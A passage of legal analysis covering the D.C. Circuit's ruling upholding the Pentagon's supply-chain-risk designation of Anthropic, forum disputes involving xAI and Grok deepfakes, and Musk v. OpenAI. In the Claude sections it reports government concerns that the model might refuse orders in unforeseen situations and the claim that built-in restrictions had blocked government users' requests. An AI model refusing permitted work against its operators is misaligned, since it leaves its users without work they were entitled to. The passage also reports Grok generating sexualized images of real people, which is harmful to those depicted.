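At the argument, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Katsas suggested that even setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, the Pentagon would still have a concern: "The model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach"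 (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

On 3 June the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation. To let the court review the June decision as well as the March one, Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions and denied both in September.

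### How far judges defer on national security

In the older cases, judges deferred to the executive more on facts and predictions than on the meaning of the law. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a labourer at a naval submarine facility who lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that a civil service review board could not reconsider the Navy's judgment. The justices reasoned that a clearance decision requires predicting how somebody will handle secrets, and that the agency responsible for the secrets should make that prediction. But they also said that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress did provide for court review of section 4713 decisions. *Egan* therefore supports giving weight to the Pentagon's predictions, but it does not excuse a court from examining them.

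In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully, which a federal statute made a crime. The Supreme Court accepted the government's assessment that even peaceful help could strengthen such organisations, because officials often have to rely on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence. But it did not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. Judge Lin quoted this decision in the San Francisco case when she declined to abdicate the judicial role.

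Under *Loper Bright* (2024), a judge may not accept an agency's reading of a statute merely because it is reasonable. The Supreme Court left in place judges' deference to agencies on questions of fact. It also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion by using flexible words such as "reasonable".

Katsas and Rao called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on questions involving "assessments of national security". This phrase alarmed CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case and criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). But the two judges deferred mostly on facts and predictions. As *Loper Bright* requires, they interpreted section 4713 for themselves, using dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. Their reading probably mattered more to the outcome than the deference did.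 Once they had defined "supply chain risk" broadly, they had little left to review except the Pentagon's predictions.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

Under section 4713, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product at any stage from design to retirement. The person's purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it.

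Anthropic argued that Congress wanted to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so the definition required ill intent. Judges Katsas and Rao disagreed. As CCIA recounts, they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". In the majority's terms, Anthropic controls Claude in a way that denies some uses of it, because it trains Claude to turn down certain requests. They held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions".

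Some of the wording supports a broad reading of section 4713. Section 3252, the narrower statute, covers only an "adversary" and ends its list of verbs with "subvert". Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713, which suggests it wanted a broader law. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which it would hardly have needed to do if all of them required malice.

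Henderson's dissent was about this definition. She read the verbs together, following the rule that a general term at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific terms before it. A museum that tells visitors not to "scratch, deface or otherwise alter" a painting, for example, is not complaining about its restorers. Henderson also drew on the law's legislative history, meaning the records of its passage through Congress. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, the law did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary of the case has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the opposite of her view.)

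Henderson's reading explains more of the list. If any control over a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no reason to mention sabotage or malicious functions. Her reading also avoids an odd result of the majority's definition, under which, she pointed out, any contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. That definition does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from other AI developers, which also train their models to refuse some requests, or from ordinary software companies, which limit what customers can do with their products.

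Katsas and Rao could answer that the definition is only one of several requirements. The secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. But judges are most likely to defer on these findings. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

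### The next version of Claude

Anthropic told this court too that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for a model already in use. The majority responded that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The Pentagon would therefore have to keep accepting new models from a company that wanted to restrict their use.

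Katsas used Anthropic's own account of its training as evidence of how much control the company has over which requests Claude will carry out. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document setting out principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic had also blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The company regards these as safety measures, but Katsas counted them as evidence of its control. He added that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

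The majority also relied on a dispute about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that the episode created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Katsas concluded that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

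Deference made the most difference here. Katsas and Rao did not have to find that Anthropic would probably sabotage a model, because the statute covers a risk that somebody "may" manipulate a product. Like the Navy in *Egan*, the Pentagon was predicting how someone it had come to distrust would behave. The prediction was not absurd. The Pentagon tests each version of a model before using it, but testers cannot try every situation that might arise in a war, and the model could refuse an order in one they had not foreseen.

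But there was little evidence for the prediction. As Lin had found, Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in its contract. To predict that Claude would refuse to fire, the Pentagon had to assume that Anthropic would start training those prohibitions into the version it sold to the military without disclosing it. The concern about unpredictability applies to every developer, as the government had in effect conceded to Lin. Anthropic differed from the others in its contract dispute and the loss of trust that followed.

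### Less intrusive measures

The Pentagon had narrower options, such as ending its own contracts with Anthropic or keeping Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems while allowing it for office work. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, noted that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

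Katsas and Rao accepted that none of this was reasonably available. They wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. The statute's text gives this some support, because "reasonably" lets the secretary consider cost and time, and even under *Loper Bright* a court can respect the discretion that such a word gives an official. The argument is most convincing for subcontractors, because cancelling the Pentagon's own contracts would not have removed Claude from products that other companies built for the military.

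But nearly any narrower measure takes more work than a total ban. If avoiding that work is enough to justify a total ban, Congress's requirement will rarely prevent one. The Pentagon also did not have to study every use of Claude to exempt the obviously harmless ones.

Henderson did not address this requirement or the issues that follow. She thought Congress had not authorised the designation at all, and that this was enough to decide the case.

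### Notice after the decision

Anthropic received the Pentagon's supporting materials on 19 March, about two weeks after the designation. It responded, but the Pentagon rejected the response on 3 June. Under section 4713, Anthropic should normally have been able to respond before the designation, but Hegseth skipped that step by citing an urgent national security interest. Anthropic complains that he did so "in a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

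The majority avoided deciding under the statute whether the urgency was real. It held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since "already mounted a failed challenge" with the Pentagon, and so could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This makes some practical sense, because if the court had sent the matter back, Anthropic would probably have repeated its arguments and Hegseth would probably have rejected them again.

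But an agency could use the same reasoning in almost every case. It could designate a supplier first, invite comments later, reject them, and then cite the rejection as proof that the supplier had lost nothing. A response is also more likely to persuade an official who has not yet committed to a decision, and Hegseth had publicly announced his on 27 February, five days before Anthropic received the formal notice.

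The constitutional claim required the majority to address timing more directly. Anthropic could cite *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned an order that a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In an opinion by Henderson, the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, even though national security was at stake. But *Ralls* helps Anthropic less than it might, because the Pentagon eventually gave its reasons and considered a response.

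An older D.C. Circuit decision, *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), is closer on timing. It held that the government must notify even an alleged terrorist organisation before designating it, unless it shows a particular need to delay notice. Katsas and Rao held that the need to move quickly justified giving Anthropic its hearing afterwards. They deferred to the Pentagon on this question of fact, but the facts suggested little urgency. The two sides had been negotiating for months, and the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. Excluding Anthropic from new contracts may have been more urgent than removing Claude from existing ones, but a few days' notice would hardly have endangered either.

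### The contract clause and the speech

Like Lin, the majority accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the speech had caused it. But Katsas and Rao found no causal connection, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

Their main evidence was the timeline, which law professor Eugene Volokh quotes at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the clause.

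The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. In any case, Hegseth's post was also about the contract. In it, he called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon, repeated his demand for unrestricted access, and accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

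The timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the designation, but it explains less well why the Pentagon went beyond cancelling the contract. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's hostility in the press, so at least one official counted the company's public statements against it. The majority also remarked, correctly, that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous, but Anthropic was challenging its exclusion from the whole supply chain.

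This conclusion is in some tension with the majority's account of the risk. If the danger comes from Anthropic's control over training, it would have remained even if the company had signed the clause. Yet Hegseth was prepared to accept a signature. The two can be reconciled if the refusal persuaded the Pentagon that Anthropic might use its control against the military's wishes. But then the company's willingness to state and defend a limit is part of what made it a risk.

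An AI developer can campaign freely for AI safety, but under the finding on causation, the First Amendment may not protect it from exclusion if it keeps a usage policy that the Pentagon considers unacceptable. The majority did not decide whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons or whether Anthropic was right to withhold it, and neither answer would have mattered under the majority's definition of risk.

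### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that an American company with a record of serving the government had received less due process protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", a reference to the line of cases that began with the 2001 decision. Finally, it challenged the findings on harmless error and retaliation.

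Anthropic's best argument is probably the one about the statute, because Henderson has already written the case for it and the consequences reach far beyond Anthropic. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) supports it by arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while statements in Congress during the law's passage point to different threats. He concedes that such statements cannot settle a case. Some judges distrust them because a law's supporters can say things in a hearing that Congress never voted on. But they are more useful than usual here, because "manipulate" has both a neutral and a sinister meaning and a dictionary cannot show which one Congress intended.

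A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a full-court rehearing, and they rarely do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will this time, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but they are too few to establish how often it does. The importance of the statutory question and the dissent by Henderson, a Republican appointee, also improve Anthropic's chances.

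Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the full court to take the case. The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the designation. The Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it unless the judges also granted the stay that the panel refused in April. Those contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

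## Why one dispute went to two courts, and how parties choose a forum

Anthropic filed two cases on the same day because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes, and Congress had created a special route to court for only one of them. The Pentagon sent a separate letter for each designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

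A supplier that wants to challenge an exclusion under section 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. That court has exclusive review, meaning that no other court may review an "action taken under" that section, according to its opinion. Exclusive review also covered Anthropic's constitutional objections to the section 4713 designation, so both courts ruled on free speech and due process. As a result, an appeals court, which normally reviews lower courts' rulings, was also the first to consider this part of the dispute.

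Congress did not assign section 3252 challenges to a particular court, so Anthropic followed the normal rule and sued in a district court. It used the same suit to challenge the president's directive and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Anthropic could not safely have put everything into one case. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the 60 days would have run out in early May, long before she reached a final decision. The D.C. Circuit can hear a case directly only where a statute allows it.

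### Forced division and forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing a court because it seems likely to favor your side. It is usually legal, because the rules often allow a case to be filed in several courts, but judges tend to dislike it. Anthropic was not forum shopping when it went to the D.C. Circuit, because it could not have brought that case in any other court.

Anthropic did have some choice about where to file the other case. A company suing federal agencies can generally file where it is based, where the events took place or where one of the agencies is. Anthropic chose its home city, where Democratic presidents appointed most of the federal judges. That may have been part of the reason, but a company's headquarters is also the most ordinary place for it to sue, and Anthropic could not choose its judge.

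The Pentagon had more influence than Anthropic over how the dispute was divided. By invoking section 4713 as well as section 3252, it ensured that its broader designation would go to the D.C. Circuit. There is no evidence that officials did this to get a friendlier court, and the D.C. Circuit was not an obvious choice for that, since most of its active judges are also Democratic appointees. The panel that refused the stay in April happened to consist of three Republican appointees, Henderson, Katsas and Rao. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Robert Wilkins, an Obama appointee, sat with Katsas and Rao when the court set the first deadlines on 13 March, before Henderson replaced him.

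In a clearer example of forum shopping, two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X and the AI developer xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, over alleged anticompetitive conduct. X is based in Bastrop, elsewhere in the state. Judge Mark Pittman complained about forum shopping and sarcastically suggested that the companies move their headquarters to Fort Worth, according to MEXC. But he kept the case because neither Apple nor OpenAI had asked him to move it and the regional appeals court's precedents limited his power to do so on his own.

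### Comparing the two rulings

CCIA, a technology trade association, wrote that the D.C. Circuit "found the opposite" of what Lin had found. This is true of some issues, but on others the courts were applying different laws.

| Issue | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control that denies some uses of a product, whatever the motive | Different statutory wording |
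| Cause of the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause | Opposite conclusions from overlapping facts |
| Notice | The Pentagon had to give it beforehand | A hearing afterwards was enough | Opposite views of the urgency |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could choose "a clean break" | Same statutory phrase, more deference |

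Both courts could be right about the definition. Section 4713 has broader wording than section 3252, so a supplier could be a risk under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

The findings on cause are harder to reconcile. Lin also ruled on a government-wide ban and a ban on private business, which are hard to explain as a response to one contract clause. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Officials may have excluded Anthropic because of the clause and then imposed the wider bans because of its criticism. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations, and Michael's complaint about the press was evidence in both cases.

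The courts also used testimony from the same witness, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, for different purposes. Lin cited Kaplan's declaration as part of the evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model already in use. Katsas cited Kaplan's account of how training makes Claude follow certain principles. These statements are consistent because a company can have a great deal of control over its next model but none over one already in use.

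On the question of notice, Lin relied largely on D.C. Circuit precedents, including those on alleged terrorist organisations. She saw "no principled basis" for treating a section 3252 designation differently. A month later, the D.C. Circuit found the situation urgent enough to let the Pentagon hear Anthropic after designating it.

The two courts came closest to a direct conflict over statutory language on the question of less intrusive measures. Both statutes use the same phrase, but Lin wanted evidence that somebody had considered the alternatives, while the D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with the Pentagon's reasons for a total ban.

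This is not yet a circuit split, which is a disagreement between federal appeals courts on a question of law. Lin is a district judge, so her ruling does not bind judges in other cases, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on any of these issues. If it agrees with her about free speech or due process, there could be a split on those subjects. A split over the meaning of section 4713 is impossible because only the D.C. Circuit hears cases under that section.

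### What a contractor can do with Claude

Together, the two rulings let a defence contractor use Claude for its own accounting, in its commercial products and in work for civilian agencies that allow it. Lin's judgment removed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the section 4713 letter applied only to Pentagon procurement, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises contractors. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, had already restored Anthropic's products in April, after Lin's preliminary injunction.

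A contractor cannot hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work or build Claude into a product for the Pentagon. It may also be unable to use Claude internally to do that work. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the section 4713 designation applies to contractors mainly through a standard contract clause. The clause prohibits using an excluded supplier's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the contractor never delivers them to the government. A contractor that finds such a use must report it within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level.

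Software development is the hardest case. Suppose a contractor's engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary commercial licence to write software for a Pentagon system. The government's lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not prohibit this. A&O Shearman warned that a strict reading of the section 4713 clause could prohibit it, because the engineers would be using Claude to perform the contract.

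The clause may not have applied at all. Its title refers to "orders" under the 2018 Act, and Wiley noted in April that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic under that Act. But few contractors would want to risk a Pentagon contract on that argument. By July, contractors were receiving requests to certify their position on Anthropic, and Mayer Brown advised them to read each request line by line before signing. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor may legally use Claude for civilian work but still decide that keeping it out of military work costs more than replacing it. Anthropic could therefore lose some of the business that Lin's judgment protected.

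### Money claims against the government

If Anthropic had sued the government for damages for breach of contract, it would probably have needed a third court. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington that sits without juries. It can award damages but usually cannot order an agency to continue a contract.

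Plaintiffs often try to avoid this court by presenting a contract dispute as a challenge to unlawful agency action. Judges then look at where the plaintiff's rights come from and what it wants the court to do. Anthropic relied on the Constitution and federal statutes and asked for orders against the government's measures, not for payment, so its case could stay in San Francisco. The government argued that Anthropic had received enough due process partly because it could sue for breach of contract later, but Lin rejected this argument.

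It can be hard to tell which court should hear a claim. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the plaintiffs challenged both the cancellation of research grants and the policy behind it. The Supreme Court concluded that they could probably challenge the policy in a district court but had to bring their claims over the cancelled grants in the Court of Federal Claims. An AI developer that lost a contract over its usage policy might also have to split its claims between the two courts.

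A contract claim could clarify what a safety commitment means, because the judge might have to interpret the usage policy as a term of the contract to decide whether the government owed damages. Neither court needed to do that in Anthropic's cases.

### Incorporation and removal

In disputes between private parties, the choice of court depends more on where a company is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, because anyone can generally sue it in either state. The law of the state of incorporation governs the duties that directors owe to the company and its owners. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law would govern a dispute over their directors' loyalty to a safety mission even if a California judge heard it. A Delaware company can also require its shareholders to bring such disputes in Delaware, where a specialist court decides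 them without a jury.

Companies can change their state of incorporation if they dislike its courts. Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2024, less than five months after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package.

Defendants also have some say. A company sued in state court can often move the case to the federal court for the same area, which is called removal. Removal is allowed if a federal court could have heard the case from the start. But if the case qualifies only because the parties come from different states, a defendant generally can't remove it from a court in the defendant's home state. A user from Ohio who sues a San Francisco developer in a California state court can therefore usually keep the case there. Plaintiffs can also switch courts, as Musk did when he dropped a state suit against OpenAI and filed a federal one.

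### Clauses in the terms of service

Many developers use their terms of service to choose the forum in advance. A forum clause requires users to sue in a particular place, and an arbitration clause sends them to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Under *Atlantic Marine Construction v. U.S. District Court* (2013), federal judges must enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases. Courts enforce arbitration clauses at least as strictly. In 2022, Congress allowed people alleging sexual assault or harassment to refuse arbitration that they had agreed to before the dispute arose, but this exception doesn't cover forum clauses.

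A forum clause binds only people who agreed to it, and websites often ask for agreement in small print next to a button. In a 2026 privacy suit, Grok users accused xAI of disclosing their private conversations to third parties. xAI asked for a transfer to Texas, citing a 2025 clause that named the courts of Tarrant County and a broader 2026 clause that required a federal court there, PPC Land reported. Both sides accepted that the case should move if the users had agreed to the terms. The judge found that they had not, because xAI had not properly obtained their consent on either the sign-up screen or the chat screen, according to a legal commentary reposted on bubbles.town.

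X has had more success enforcing its forum-selection clause. In October 2025 a federal judge in California transferred an antitrust suit by Eliza Labs, a maker of AI agents, to the Northern District of Texas. The judge found that Eliza had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to escape the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). A software company that depends on another company's platform can reasonably be expected to read its terms, but this is harder to expect of a person who accepted them to get back to a social media feed.

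### St. Clair and xAI

Ashley St. Clair's dispute with xAI shows how several of these rules can apply at once. St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleged that its Grok chatbot had altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations. She said she had asked for the images to come down, but xAI had failed to remove them (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). She told Fortune (2026) that X users had made some of the images from pictures on her own profile.

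St. Clair called Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and asked the court to order a stop to further images. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. She argued that the law did not protect xAI because Grok, not a user, had created the images.

The parties first fought over where the case would be heard. The case moved to federal court in New York the same day, and xAI filed its own suit against St. Clair in the Northern District of Texas, The Verge reported. Removal could move the case only to a federal court in New York, so xAI needed the forum clause in its terms of service to bring the dispute to Texas. It claimed that St. Clair had broken those terms by suing in New York. In April she asked the Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, to dismiss xAI's suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" and accusing the company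 of using the clause to pre-empt her case (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*).

Neither judge appears to have decided which court should hear the dispute. Law360 lists St. Clair's April motion as the latest development in both the Texas suit and the New York suit, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*

xAI can argue that St. Clair had an account, accepted the terms and must keep her side of the bargain. This is a strong argument if the company can prove which terms she accepted and when. But a person does not need to use Grok for somebody else to undress her with it. If the clause covers only disputes about a customer's own use of the service, it may not reach St. Clair's complaint about what other people did. And if it does reach it, a victim with an account would have to sue in Texas, while a victim without one could sue at home over identical images.

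The choice of court could affect the law applied to the case as well as travel costs. A Texas case would go to a different appeals court, which might read Section 230 differently. Under *Atlantic Marine*, when a case moves because of a forum clause, the new court does not apply the original court's rules for deciding which state's law governs. St. Clair might have to argue about whether New York's public nuisance law still governed her claim.

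Three other X users who sued over Grok deepfakes have had the same dispute over where their case should be heard. xAI said that each had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using the account, and that three judges in the district had already enforced X's Texas clause. The users' lawyers replied that the company had changed the terms during the lawsuit and had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. One user had opened his account in 2009. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that the company was engaged in "a form of judge shopping" because it expected the Texas judges to be more favourable. Unlike Anthropic in its two filings, xAI relied on a clause that it had written for itself.

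### The case for several courts, and against

Splitting a dispute between courts is expensive, which is hardest on individuals. St. Clair has to pay for lawyers in two states before any judge considers whether Grok was safe. Anthropic could afford two cases, but the two courts made contradictory findings about why the Pentagon had excluded it. Contractors had to work out which uses of Claude each ruling allowed. The Ninth Circuit appeal has been on hold since April pending the Washington case.

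Congress also has a good reason to give some cases to a single court. The Pentagon buys from suppliers all over the country, and it would be impractical for section 4713 to mean different things in California and Virginia.

But a single court can make a mistake that applies everywhere. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" now covers every supplier subject to section 4713, and no other appeals court can disagree with it. Supreme Court review is also less likely, because the justices often wait for appeals courts to disagree before taking a case. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the reading. Anthropic's separate case in San Francisco gave it some protection while the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in force. Without that case, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings might have lasted through the spring and summer.

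The argument for a single court is strongest on what the statute means and weakest on the officials' motives, because motive is a question of fact that a trial judge is better placed to investigate. Congress could keep exclusive review for section 4713 and let the D.C. Circuit send disputed facts to a district judge, as the law already allows for certain other agencies' decisions. Under that arrangement, one judge could have examined the officials' motives for both designations.

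## Musk v. OpenAI: a founder's attempt to enforce a nonprofit mission

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for turning a charity he had helped fund into a profit-making business. He wanted a court to make a developer keep a commitment, unlike Anthropic, which had gone to court because the government punished it for keeping one. Musk lost on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in the federal district court in Oakland, California, because he had waited too long to sue. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

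### The promises and the money

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. It made its most formal promises in the certificates of incorporation it filed in Delaware and California, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). OpenAI declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its technology would benefit the public. It also promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would try to publish its work for anyone to use. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" gave it wide discretion not to publish.

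Musk relied more on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a plan to him for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed, and some favoured a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. That September he told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a "firm commitment" to keep it a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent a similar assurance.

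Musk derived two conditions on his gifts from these exchanges: OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would be open source. The founders had also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk did not make that one of his conditions. Even a complete victory would therefore not have limited how dangerous a model OpenAI could build. No contract or gift agreement contained either condition.

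Sources differ on how much Musk gave. His lawyer put the total at about $45 million in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and a month later Gonzalez Rogers described a figure of more than $44 million as undisputed. In January 2026, with fuller evidence, she put it at approximately $38 million. That figure is more reliable because she broke it down in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw's copy). Musk paid $12.7 million towards the rent on OpenAI's offices and gave much of the rest in quarterly instalments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

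### From state court to a federal trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of breach of contract, a difficult claim to make because there was no signed contract. He withdrew the suit in June, before a judge had ruled on it, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. By November he had expanded it to 26 claims, made his company xAI a plaintiff and added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant. He also named California's attorney general as a defendant, because the attorney general had not responded to an invitation to join him as a plaintiff.

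Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting further into a for-profit business. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but thought it "a toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust, which was not enough for an injunction. OpenAI had produced evidence that Musk himself had considered making the company a for-profit.

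She was more sympathetic on the other parts of the test. She wrote that if a trust existed, an injunction would serve the public, because donors had taken tax deductions for gifts that OpenAI might now use to build a private business. She offered to hold a trial on this claim within months, but the trial did not begin until April 2026. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so by the time of the trial Musk was asking the court to undo the conversion he had wanted it to prevent.

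Gonzalez Rogers divided the case into two phases and took the claims about OpenAI's founding promises first. OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, arguing that Musk had no standing, that no trust existed and that he had sued too late. She rejected the motion on 15 January 2026 because the two sides disagreed about important facts. Musk could pursue claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. Good Morning America (2026) reported that by the time of the trial, his only remaining claims against OpenAI were for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust.

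### How a gift becomes a charitable trust

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use assets for the charitable purpose for which a donor gave them. Under California law, the donor must show an intention to create a trust, provide property for it, and have a charitable purpose. Nobody disputed that Musk had provided money, but OpenAI's lawyers challenged the claim over the purpose of his gifts.

If somebody gives money to a hospital for its general purposes, the hospital can spend it as it likes and there is no trust, but if the gift is specifically for medical research, the hospital holds the money in trust and must spend it on research. OpenAI argued that Musk's gift was general, in keeping with OpenAI's mission but without further restriction. Musk answered that his two conditions made the gift specific.

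Gonzalez Rogers followed the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which courts often consult. She held that a donor's purpose can be something the charity already does, as research is for a research hospital. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached the two conditions.

Her comparison is inexact because a donor who pays for research selects one of a hospital's activities, while Musk's conditions described OpenAI as a whole. If a donor could create a trust simply by expecting a charity to stay as it is, few gifts would count as general. Musk did more than expect this, because he threatened to stop paying. But he made the threat in September 2017, after he had given most of the money, which weakened his argument.

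### Who may enforce a charitable trust

American law traditionally left it to the state attorney general to sue when a charity's money was misused. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustee themselves, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public, and charities would spend much of their money on lawyers if any member of the public could sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court also allowed suits by a charity's trustees and others with a "special interest", partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity.

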